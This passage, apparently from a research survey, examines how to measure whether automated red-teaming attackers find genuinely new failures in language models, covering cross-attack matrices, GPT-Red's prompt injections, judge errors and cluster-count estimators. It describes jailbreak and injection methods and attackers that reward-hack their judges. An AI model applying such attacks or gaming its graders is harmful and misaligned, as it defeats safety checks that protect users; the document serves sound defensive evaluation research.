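| Active Attacks | 88.8% | 55.0% | 48.5% | 28.1% | 0.4% |

Active Attacks ranks third of the four methods by success on the original defender, but first in the matrix. Its attacks were the most likely to work on defenders trained against other methods, and the defender trained against it resisted nearly all attacks. This is good evidence that it found failures the other methods had missed.

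The table leaves out the two simple methods because fewer than 2% of their prompts worked even on the original defenders. The paper's main averages include them, which makes every defender look more resistant. The defender trained on proportional sampling resisted 91.0% of attacks by the paper's average, but 86.7% of attacks from the four methods in the table.

The abstract of *Active Attacks* reports that the method improved cross-attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, "a relative gain greater than 400x", and the conference version keeps both figures. These are two different entries in the matrix of attackers and defenders, not one quantity before and after an improvement. Attacks from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time on a defender trained on proportional sampling, and attacks from proportional sampling succeeded 0.07% of the time on a defender trained on Active Attacks.

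Both figures come from one of the four defenders. The 31.28% success rate has a standard deviation of 25.52 percentage points across seeds. If each run used 1,024 test prompts, 0.07% corresponds to about two successes across all three runs, and one more success would have cut the ratio by a third. For the other three defenders, the ratios are about 40, about 120 and infinite (the last has a denominator of zero). The gap between the two success rates varies much less across defenders, from 24 to 31 percentage points, so it is the better summary.

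The results across seeds also show how a narrow attacker can distort the matrix. One defender trained on proportional sampling had an average resistance of 66.67% to the novelty-bonus attacker, with a standard deviation of 47.14. Two runs at 100% and one at zero would give those figures. An attacker that keeps sending one prompt tends to succeed every time or never, so its thousand attacks provide little more information than one. Testers should repeat the attacker's training with several seeds and report the result for each seed.

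In this experiment, training the attacker took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and repairing the defender with periodic fine-tuning added only 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.76%. The defender had 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one would take longer to retrain.

The researchers also used the 1,024 prompts found against this small defender to train nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Those models resisted 97% to 99% of attacks. When trained on prompts from proportional sampling instead, eight of the nine resisted only 56% to 91%, but the ninth resisted 99.7%. The exception may be a real effect, but a model that had learned to refuse almost everything would resist about as many attacks.

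The paper measures general ability only for its smallest defender, on six tests that include science questions and school mathematics, and finds no substantial loss. It does not test whether any defender refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks. This is a real risk because the fine-tuning procedure pairs every prompt with a refusal and adds no harmless requests. Some of the prompts counted as successful attacks are also innocent. One printed example asks how doctors treat tetanus, and the judge classed the exchange as harmful specialist advice.

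The new failures may also be mostly new topics. The attacker's prompts had at most 20 tokens, which leaves little room for an elaborate technique. The researchers found that prompts from earlier methods could have a high embedding distance and still fall into one risk category, whereas examples from their own method covered six of the eleven categories. This shows a wider range of harms, but the matrix does not separate harms from techniques.

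### Controls for the retrained defender

A repair that is too narrow makes old attacks look new, and one that is too broad makes new attacks look old. Three sets of control prompts show which has happened.

- **Paraphrases of archived attacks.** The repaired defender should refuse them. A model other than the attacker should write them, and the tester should keep only those that work on the original defender. Some should apply the archived trick to a new goal, to show how far the repair reaches.
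- **Attacks with a known different strategy.** These should work on the original defender and keep working on the repaired one. Public jailbreaks are a convenient source if their strategy is absent from the archive.
- **Harmless requests.** The repaired defender should answer them, including those that merely sound dangerous.

Testers can use the first two controls to correct the result. Let $a$ be the share of paraphrases that still work after the repair, $b$ the share of different-strategy attacks that still work, and $s$ the share of the attacker's new finds that still work. If recycled attacks behave like the paraphrases and new ones behave like the different-strategy attacks, the share of finds that are new, $\nu$, satisfies

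$$s = \nu b + (1-\nu)a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nu = \frac{s-a}{b-a}.$$

Suppose 40 of 100 finds still work, so $s = 0.40$, and $b = 0.85$. If 5% of paraphrases work ($a = 0.05$), the estimate is 0.35/0.80, or 44% new. If 35% work ($a = 0.35$), it drops to 0.05/0.50, or 10% new. The standard error also rises from about 6 points to about 10, even before allowing for error in $a$ and $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are too close, the tester can't use the repaired defender to tell old attacks from new ones and needs a different repair.

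The correction can be wrong if a new find is closer to the archive than the different-strategy attacks are, because the repair may then partly cover it. Testers can check how much the result depends on the repair by training several copies of the defender for different lengths of time. If all the copies refuse the paraphrases but an attack still works on every copy, that attack is a strong candidate for a new failure.

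Two published experiments include controls similar to these, although neither used them to measure novelty. In the first, Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender remained weak against DAN, the collection of unfamiliar jailbreaks mentioned earlier. Training cut the attack success rate by about two fifths on DAN, compared with at least three quarters on three other benchmarks. The defender still answered 93.6% of the harmless requests in one test, down from 95.6%, and 88.8% in another, down from 99.2%. It had therefore learned more than to refuse requests in general, and the DAN attacks probably exploit weaknesses that its training did not repair.

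In the second experiment, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models together (*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*). They then attacked the defenders with their own attacker and three established methods, PAIR, TAP and GCG. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise readable prompts, while GCG searches for strings of characters that usually make no sense to a reader.

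| Defender | Own attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen, trained | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama, original | 34.4% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama, trained | 9.7% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

Training protected the defenders against readable attacks from all three sources, but less well against GCG, which Paulus and colleagues had not designed their method to stop. The three established methods searched for new attacks on each defender, so these figures measure what an adaptive attacker could still find, whereas a replay would measure which old attacks still worked.

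On a set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, compliance fell from 100% to 94.4% for the trained Qwen model and from 98.8% to 69.9% for the trained Llama model. Some of the Llama model's apparent resistance may therefore be general caution. On a second set of harmless prompts, however, compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%, so testers should use more than one set.

### Scoring P and Q by behaviour

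Attacker P rewords the archive's fictional framing, and attacker Q keeps most of the archived wording but changes the format of the answer. Suppose fictional framing works on all three held-out models, while the format change works on only one. When all eight attacks are replayed, P has a transfer rate of 12 out of 12 and Q has 4 out of 12, so P ranks first on transfer even though it found nothing new.

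Q ranks first on the retrained-defender test if the repair is sound. The table shows the results for three possible repairs, with 20 control prompts of each kind.

| | Sound repair | Memorised wording | Refuses nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| P's attacks that still work | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Q's attacks that still work | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Paraphrases that still work | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
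| Different-strategy attacks that still work | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harmless requests answered | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The result reverses if the defender has only memorised the wording of the archived attacks. It recognises Q's attacks because they reuse the archived sentences, and it misses P's because every word is different. Without controls, a tester would conclude that P had found four new failures and Q none. The 16 successful paraphrases reveal this mistake, but the harmless requests don't, because a defender that has learned too little still answers them normally.

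### GPT-Red and the falling success rate

OpenAI has retrained defenders on a far larger scale. It trained an attacker alongside a varied group of defenders, using as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. It rewarded the attacker for causing valid failures, and the defenders for resisting attacks and completing their original tasks. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections to train GPT-5.6.

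*GPT-Red* reports that an early version of the attacker found a class of injections that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The finished attacker's direct prompt injections succeed on GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time.

The fall from 95% to below 10% is evidence that the repair was effective, but it does not show that the class was new when the attacker found it. To show that the class was new, OpenAI would need to train a defender on the injections it already knew about and find that the class still worked against it. The 95% success rate on GPT-5.1, a released model, is an informal version of this test and suggests that earlier safety training had not covered the class.

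OpenAI was more specific about novelty in its account of the earlier attacker for the Atlas browser agent. It reported attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in external reports, but it did not say how many there were or how it decided that two strategies were different.

The 0.05% figure is for an attacker facing a defender trained on that attacker's own output. Such results lie on the diagonal of the cross-attack matrix and are usually low. In *Active Attacks*, every method succeeded about 2% of the time or less against a defender trained on its own attacks, even when that defender remained vulnerable to other attackers. OpenAI tested its attacker in environments held out of training, so the defender had not simply memorised the scenarios, but the attacks still came from the same source as those used in training.

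Other results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol is less secure than the 0.05% success rate implies. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeed, which is 76 times that rate. The rate for the older "Fake Chain-of-Thought" class could also be much higher than 0.05%, because OpenAI says only that it is below 10%. If it is close to 10%, these attacks, which an early version of the attacker found, now succeed against the model more often than the finished attacker's own.

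OpenAI also says that, as the defenders improve, the attacker "is forced to discover stronger and more diverse attacks". The post supports the claim of strength, since the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. But the post doesn't measure diversity, for example by reporting the number of strategies in use or the share of attacks that still work on a defender trained on earlier rounds. One new class of attack could reflect growing diversity, or an attacker that finds one trick at a time and repeats it. Tava's attackers came to use a narrower range of attacks even though their defender kept changing.

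The post also says that normal capabilities were unaffected and that OpenAI designed tests for excessive refusal, but it gives no figures. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from recognising malicious instructions and how much from greater caution.

Even with perfect controls, a fall in one attacker's success rate would not show that the defender has no other failures. *GPT-Red* reports that its attacker has had less training on images and other non-text inputs, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. A low success rate is therefore least informative in those areas. Within the areas it covers, the attacker may also have stopped trying approaches that once failed but would work on the newest defender.

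Searching for new attacks can produce very different results from rerunning the old ones, as Samvelyan and colleagues found when they searched again after fine-tuning their model. The equivalent check for GPT-5.6 Sol would be to train a new attacker against it from scratch, then replay its successful attacks on a defender trained on everything GPT-Red had found.

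## Comparing update rules fairly

A developer choosing between update rules wants to know which one finds more new failures for the same effort. The best measure is therefore the number of failures that pass the repair test against earlier finds and that a person has confirmed. Most researchers instead report attack success rates, usually with a diversity score, and even the success rates are often not comparable.

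### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) says that two rates can be meaningfully compared only if both estimate the same quantity and each estimates it accurately.

Their main example breaks the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method, which draws many answers to a request under different sampling settings, succeeded on 89% of goals, compared with 31% for GCG. But they drew 392 answers per goal for their own method and only one for GCG. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

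Repeating a request unchanged can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests from a published study to a Llama 2 model 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, although with a different judge. Both figures partly reflect poorly chosen requests, since some were harmless, such as a question about how adult websites charge their users.

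Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many answers each could draw. Against one defender, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 answers per goal, and an attack that nests stories inside each other succeeded on 32% with one. When each could draw at most five, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. The researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

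### Giving each attacker the same chance

Each attacker should have the same number of queries to the defender and the judge, including the queries it uses in training. Otherwise, an update rule can look better just because its attacker made more attempts. The comparison should also include the untrained attacker, which uses the whole training budget for extra attempts. If it finds as many new failures as the trained attacker, the update rule was no better than making more attempts.

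Researchers should report queries and training examples separately, because the two can differ greatly. In each round of Diao and colleagues' method, the attacker writes five prompts for each of 5,000 sets of examples, and the defender answers each prompt five times. The judge therefore labels 125,000 answers, but the attacker trains on only about 4,800 pairs of prompts.

A fair comparison also gives each update rule the same amount of tuning. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA researchers tried several defenders, judges, reward values and lengths of training, then chose the attacker with the best validation results. They lacked the resources to try other weights for their diversity reward. Plain reinforcement learning therefore had more chances to do well than the version with the diversity reward, so the experiment does not show which rule is better when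 both are well tuned.

Comparing variety requires an equal number of successes from each attacker, but that comparison ignores how many queries each attacker needed to get them. A developer with a fixed budget should also compare new failures per thousand queries, which accounts for how often each attacker succeeds.

Comparing attackers only after the same number of rounds favours slow learners, because an attacker that has barely changed still has its original variety. Tava's experiment with half the usual learning rate suggested this. Comparing attackers only when they succeed equally often avoids this error but doesn't show how many rounds each one needed, and one may reach that level in three rounds and another in twelve. Saving a copy of each attacker after every round allows both comparisons.

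Each rule needs several training runs because chance can make one run much more varied than another, as it did early in Tava's experiments. Suppose one rule finds an average of 20 new failures over three runs and another finds 14, with a standard deviation of 6 between runs of the same rule. The standard error of the difference is $6\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 4.9, so the gap of 6 could easily be due to chance. With twelve runs of each rule, the standard error would be about 2.4 and the gap would be fairly convincing. Sampling more attacks from the same three runs would not help much, because it would not reduce the variation between runs.

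All attackers also need the same starting archive. Otherwise, an attacker compared with a small archive gets credit for rediscovering failures that a larger archive already contains. After the first round, each archive also includes the failures its own attacker has found, so novelty in the latest round can be misleading. Suppose one attacker finds ten new failures in the first round and two in the second, while another finds two and then six. The second attacker does better in the second round but has found only eight failures in total, compared with twelve for the first. Researchers should compare the totals since the shared starting point.

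Finally, the score should come from a measure that no attacker was trained to improve. A held-out encoder meets this condition for text distance, and the repair test meets it if no attacker trained against the repaired defender. The final judge should also be independent of the attacks. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their judge model also helped two of the attacks write or select prompts.

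### False successes among the new finds

A judge's mistakes can favour one attacker over another. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If each goal gets one attempt, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

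Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each give harmful answers to half of the attacks. The judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge detects 76% of the first model's harmful answers and mislabels 16% of its harmless ones as harmful, but detects 90% of the second model's harmful answers and mislabels 30% of its harmless ones. The same kind of error can make two equally good attackers appear to differ if one of them draws answers that are harder for the judge to classify.

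Unusual attacks often draw answers that neither refuse nor provide what was requested. Nguyen and colleagues tested requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The measured success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. They read 50 of the answers from one defender and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Nobody had validated the stricter judge in this setting, so the 2.7% figure may also be inaccurate.

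Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unaltered requests to a model 100 times. A judge that looked for refusal phrases marked at least one attempt as a success for every request. A trained classifier did so for 80% of requests, and a language model judge did so for 50%. An informal reading put the figure at about 42%.

Reinforcement learning can make these errors more common because it rewards the attacker for them. In an early experiment by the NVIDIA researchers, the detector counted any answer containing code as malware. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which often earned it a full reward for harmless code.

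Even if a judge is equally accurate on all attacks, a larger share of apparent discoveries than of apparent repeats will be false. Suppose an attacker sends 2,000 attacks, and 1,900 of them resemble attacks in the archive. These familiar attacks work 60% of the time, and the other 100 work 10% of the time. The judge correctly labels 90% of successes and wrongly labels 10% of failures as successes.

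| | Familiar attacks | Unusual attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 1,900 | 100 |
| Real successes | 1,140 | 10 |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 1,026 | 9 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 76 | 9 |
| Share of recorded successes that are false | 7% | 50% |

Half of the 18 apparent discoveries are false, even though the judge looks reliable across all 1,120 recorded successes, of which only 85 are false. This is because most unusual attacks fail, and the judge can mistake each failure for a success. If the judge is also worse at reading strange answers and counts 20% of these failures as successes, two thirds of the apparent discoveries are false.

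This can reverse the ranking of two attackers. Suppose a second attacker, trained with a novelty bonus, sends 300 unusual attacks and all of them fail. The judge would still count 30 discoveries, so this attacker would rank above the first, which has 18.

Checking a random sample of all successes is unlikely to reveal the problem. A sample of 100 from the 1,120 would contain, on average, fewer than two of the 18 unusual ones. Evaluators should audit the novel finds separately, using written criteria for success and without knowing which attacker produced each one. They should read every novel find if there are at most a few hundred, and a random sample from each attacker if there are more. If they confirm 45 of 100 finds sampled at random from 400, the estimate is 180 real successes, with a standard error of about 17.

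The auditors should also read some unusual attacks that the judge marked as unsuccessful, since the judge may have missed real discoveries. The NVIDIA researchers found that many malware attacks marked as unsuccessful had produced code in forms that their detector did not recognise. Once people have confirmed the novel finds, testers can group them and use the repair test to count the underlying failures.

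### Discovery curves and unseen failures

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct confirmed failures against the number of queries. It makes the comparison depend less on when the researchers stopped, which matters because one attacker may lead early and then stall while another keeps finding failures.

Wei and colleagues' experiments with different prompt limits give a rough curve of vulnerabilities found against prompts used. Their search found 47 vulnerabilities with 1,000 prompts, 49 with 2,000, and 52 with no limit (about 4,700 prompts, based on the reported search efficiency). These were separate runs, so the small gains could be chance, but the search was clearly finding far fewer vulnerabilities per prompt by the end.

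Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied ecologists' methods to software testing by treating test inputs as samples and the behaviours they reveal as species. For a red team, each confirmed success can be treated as a sample and its cluster as the species.

Suppose testers group 200 successes into 12 clusters. Five clusters contain one success each, two contain two each, and the other five are large. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will open a new cluster is

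$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{5}{200} = 2.5\%,$$

where $n$ is the number of successes and $f_1$ is the number of clusters seen exactly once. To see why this works, imagine setting aside each success in turn and asking whether the other 199 already include its cluster. They do not in five cases, so five of the 200 successes would have been discoveries if they had come last. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

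The Chao1 estimator uses the rare clusters to estimate the total number of clusters, including those not yet seen:

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 12 + \frac{5^2}{2 \times 2} = 18.25,$$

where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of clusters observed and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. If many clusters have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the sample has probably missed many others. Chao1 is best read as a lower estimate, because a sample contains little information about extremely rare clusters. Böhme warns that software has a very large number of rare species, and the same may be true of a model's failures.

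Small changes in the counts can change the Chao1 estimate a lot. If one of the clusters seen twice had appeared three times, the estimate would rise from 18.25 to 24.5. False successes also have a large effect because they often form their own clusters. If an audit showed that three of the five clusters seen once were judging errors, nine clusters would remain, the Chao1 estimate would fall from 18.25 to 10, and the Good-Turing estimate would fall to 1%.

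Rarefaction compares attackers that have different numbers of successes. It calculates how many clusters a smaller random sample from the more productive attacker would contain. For a sample of $m$ successes from a total of $n$, with $n_k$ of them in cluster $k$, the expected number is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_m] = \sum_k \left[1 - \binom{n-n_k}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}\right].$$

Suppose a second attacker has 50 successes in 9 clusters. If testers randomly draw 50 of the first attacker's 200 successes, each of its five clusters with one success has a 25% chance of appearing, and each of its two clusters with two successes has a 44% chance. Its five large clusters will almost certainly appear. The expected number of clusters in the sample is therefore 1.25 + 0.88 + 5, or about 7.1. The second attacker found more clusters for the same number of successes, although the first found more overall.

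The Good-Turing estimate is useful even if no attack has succeeded. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that, when a test campaign has found no errors, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal one. An error would be a new kind of behaviour, so it cannot be more likely than new behaviour in general. A red team could group all the defender's answers by kind, including refusals. If 3 of 1,000 answers were the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next answer would be of a new kind, harmful or not, is 0.3%.

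All of these methods assume that successes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A learning attacker breaks this assumption because every update changes what it writes. If an attacker repeated one trick for five rounds, no type of success would appear exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be zero, but the next update might lead the attacker to a new strategy. Böhme describes a similar problem in fuzzers that adapt to feedback, which can discover many species in a burst.

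Testers should freeze a copy of the attacker after each chosen round and sample from it without further training. They should keep the defender fixed and draw goals at random from the same list. If the attacker adapts to replies within a conversation, they should treat the whole conversation as one draw. They can then calculate separate estimates for each copy.

Such an estimate describes what one frozen attacker can find, not how many failures the defender has. An estimate near zero means that more sampling from that attacker would probably add little, so it is time to retrain it or try another update rule. Finer clustering leaves more clusters with only one success, which raises the estimate, so testers should cluster all the attackers' successes together.

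An attack that combines two strategies can belong to two species at once. Böhme treats such cases as incidence data, which count the samples in which each species appears, as the statistician Anne Chao suggested. Testers should use the versions of these estimators designed for incidence data.

### What direct comparisons found

None of the earlier comparisons in the table meets all the conditions above, but in each of them plain reinforcement learning (RL) tended to produce repetitive attacks.

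| Comparison | Result | Did an attacker train on the measure? | Novelty across rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues: fine-tuning on successes; RL with a weak penalty | Self-BLEU of 49.8 and 84.4, with 8.7% and 42.3% success | No | No, within a batch |
| Beutel and colleagues: plain RL; curiosity bonus; style reward | Style diversity of 0.05, 0.21 and 0.48 | Yes, for the style reward | No, within a batch |
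| Wang and colleagues: fine-tuning; plain RL; sampling in proportion to reward | 60%, 58% and 74% of risk and style cells filled | No | No, within a batch |
| *Active Attacks*: sampling in proportion to reward against plain RL and a novelty bonus | 37% to 39% success on defenders trained on the other two, which scored 7% to 16% in return | No | No, between methods |

The last row is the strongest evidence that proportional sampling finds failures that plain reinforcement learning and novelty bonuses miss, because it measures behaviour on retrained defenders. The other measures compare only the text or categories of the attacks.

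The NVIDIA experiment suggests that attackers can become more successful without losing much variety. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the training goals from 34% to 85%, and the successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. However, the researchers gave every attacker instructions that named a specific example of the goal and a way to disguise it, so much of the variety may have come from the instructions. They also did not compare the attacks with those from earlier rounds.

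### GFlowNets and Stable-GFlowNet

To sample prompts in proportion to reward, a GFlowNet attacker needs to write prompt $y$ with probability $\pi(y) = R(y)/Z$, where $R(y)$ is the prompt's reward and $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can calculate that sum directly, so Lee and colleagues' attacker learns an estimate of it during training. The training loss for one prompt, called trajectory balance, is

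$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}} = \big(\log Z + \log \pi(y) - \log R(y)\big)^2.$$

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, argue that a poor estimate of $Z$ makes training unstable and can lead the attacker to collapse onto a few prompts. Their method compares two prompts at a time, so that $Z$ cancels out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTB}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2.$$

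For example, if two prompts earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is zero when the attacker is twice as likely to write the first as the second.

They also changed training to ignore pairs whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.6, because such differences may be noise from the defender's varying answers. And they removed the reward for prompts whose least likely tokens are too improbable, because the judge sometimes gave gibberish a moderate harm score and attackers learned to exploit this.

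The main experiment used an attacker and a defender with 1.5 billion parameters each. Every attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, and the researchers grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Success rate | Clusters of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.0 |
| Preference training on successes and failures | 0.5% | 5.3 |
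| Plain reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a curiosity bonus | 36.8% | 4.0 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 17.7 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134.0 |

Kwon and colleagues describe the first row as fine-tuning on public collections of harmful prompts, which also served as the starting point for training, so it does not test fine-tuning on successes. The nearest equivalent is the second row, which trains the attacker to prefer stored prompts with better results. Either rule might do better with an attacker that succeeded more often at the start, because both need successes to learn from.

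The curiosity bonus also did much worse here than in Hong and colleagues' experiments, and added less variety than in Beutel and colleagues' rerun. Different models and tuning could explain the disagreement, since researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully than their own.

The comparison between the two GFlowNets is fair in sample size, because both succeeded on more than 90% of prompts. But they used different rewards, which accounts for much of the gap in clusters. When Kwon and colleagues gave the ordinary GFlowNet their filter for improbable text, it produced 67 clusters. Comparing prompts in pairs raised this to 108, and also ignoring small reward differences raised it to 121. With the same filter, the new training method therefore produced 1.8 times as many clusters as the ordinary one, compared with 7.6 times in the main results. Replacing $Z$ with an average over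 the batch gave 106 clusters, so pairwise comparison alone had no clear advantage over this simpler method.

The measure may have favoured both GFlowNets over plain reinforcement learning. The GFlowNets train partly on stored attacks, and a new attack enters the store only if its cosine similarity to the attacks already there is below 0.4. Kwon and colleagues also used cosine similarity to count clusters. This possible bias cannot explain the difference between the two GFlowNets, since both used the same kind of store.

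Stable-GFlowNet's attacks formed 81 and 88 clusters under two other clustering methods, against 18 and 15 for the ordinary version, so its lead does not depend on one way of grouping the attacks. Its attacks also overlapped less in wording, with a Self-BLEU of 0.64 against 0.98.

Comparing equal numbers of successes changes the comparison with Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that other researchers had trained on different defenders. In one set of 1,024 prompts, Jailbreak-R1 had 79 successes in 78 clusters, and Stable-GFlowNet had 976 successes in 107 clusters. By rarefaction, a random 79 of Stable-GFlowNet's successes would cover at most about 58 clusters, even if the clusters were nearly equal in size. Jailbreak-R1's successes were therefore more varied, but Stable-GFlowNet found more clusters for the same number of attempts. A developer with a limited number of queries would prefer Stable-GFlowNet's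 result if the clusters correspond to different failures.

Kwon and colleagues tested that more directly by training defenders on each method's attacks. Against a defender trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for new prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet. The ordinary GFlowNet succeeded only 0.03% of the time against a defender trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. This is good evidence that Stable-GFlowNet found failures that the ordinary GFlowNet missed.

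The comparison is weaker evidence about the exact size of the difference, because results varied greatly between runs in some parts of the matrix. For instance, the ordinary GFlowNet's success rate against a defender trained against Rainbow Teaming averaged 64.1%, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points. The defenders kept almost the same score on a general knowledge test, but they may still needlessly refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks.

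Rainbow Teaming's results are inconsistent. The main results give it a success rate of 66.1%, but the clustering analysis lists only 38 successes, which would be 3.7% of 1,024.

In this experiment, the researchers trained each attacker against a frozen defender, then compared the finished attackers. They did not test whether Stable-GFlowNet would find more failures in a second round, after the defender had learned from the first.

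### Fine-tuning over several rounds

Multi-round pipelines come closer to that test because they retrain the attacker and the defender in turn. MART (Ge et al.) and SEAS (Diao et al.) update their attackers with the two fine-tuning rules described earlier. MART fine-tunes its defender on the defender's own earlier safe answers, while SEAS trains its defender to prefer a safe answer over a harmful one for the same prompt.

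Diao and colleagues compared the two by attacking the resulting defenders with fixed sets of prompts. After two rounds, attacks succeeded 10.95% of the time on the SEAS defender and 32.85% on one trained by a version of MART. The prompts in this test came from the dataset the researchers had built to train the SEAS attacker, which may have favoured SEAS. But the SEAS defender also did better on two outside benchmarks (6.1% against 14.7%, and 3.2% against 10.0%).

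These results cannot show which attacker found more new failures, because the two methods also train the defender differently. The starting points may have differed too. After one round, attacks still succeeded more often against the MART defender (67.9%) than they had against the SEAS defender before any safety training (62.2%).

In a second experiment, Diao and colleagues ran every version of the SEAS attacker against every version of the defender, which provides some evidence across rounds. The table compares the attacker that produced the defender's latest training prompts with the next version of the attacker.

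| Defender | Attacker it had just trained on | Next version of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 16.4% | 59.0% |
| After round 2 | 14.6% | 51.5% |
| After round 3 | 24.9% | 74.0% |

The next attacker had not trained against the new defender, since both had learned from the same round of attacks, but it still succeeded about three to four times as often as its predecessor. It may have exploited failures that the defender's training had not covered, or used stronger versions of the same tricks. The first retrained attacker also succeeded more often against the original defender, 88% of the time compared with 55%, so at least some of the gain came from greater general skill.

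The defender's retraining was also fairly light, so old attacks may have kept working. In each round, the defender trained on 2,000 pairs of safe and harmful answers, mixed with 7,000 to 14,000 pairs of general data.

With a few changes, Diao and colleagues' design could be used to compare update rules fairly. Researchers could start every rule from the same attacker and the same round's results, give each rule an equal budget, and retrain several attackers with each. They could then freeze those attackers, draw the same number of prompts from each, and replay the successful prompts on a single defender. That defender would already have been repaired against the shared archive and checked with control prompts. After people audited the attacks that still worked, further repairs would show how many separate failures each rule had found.
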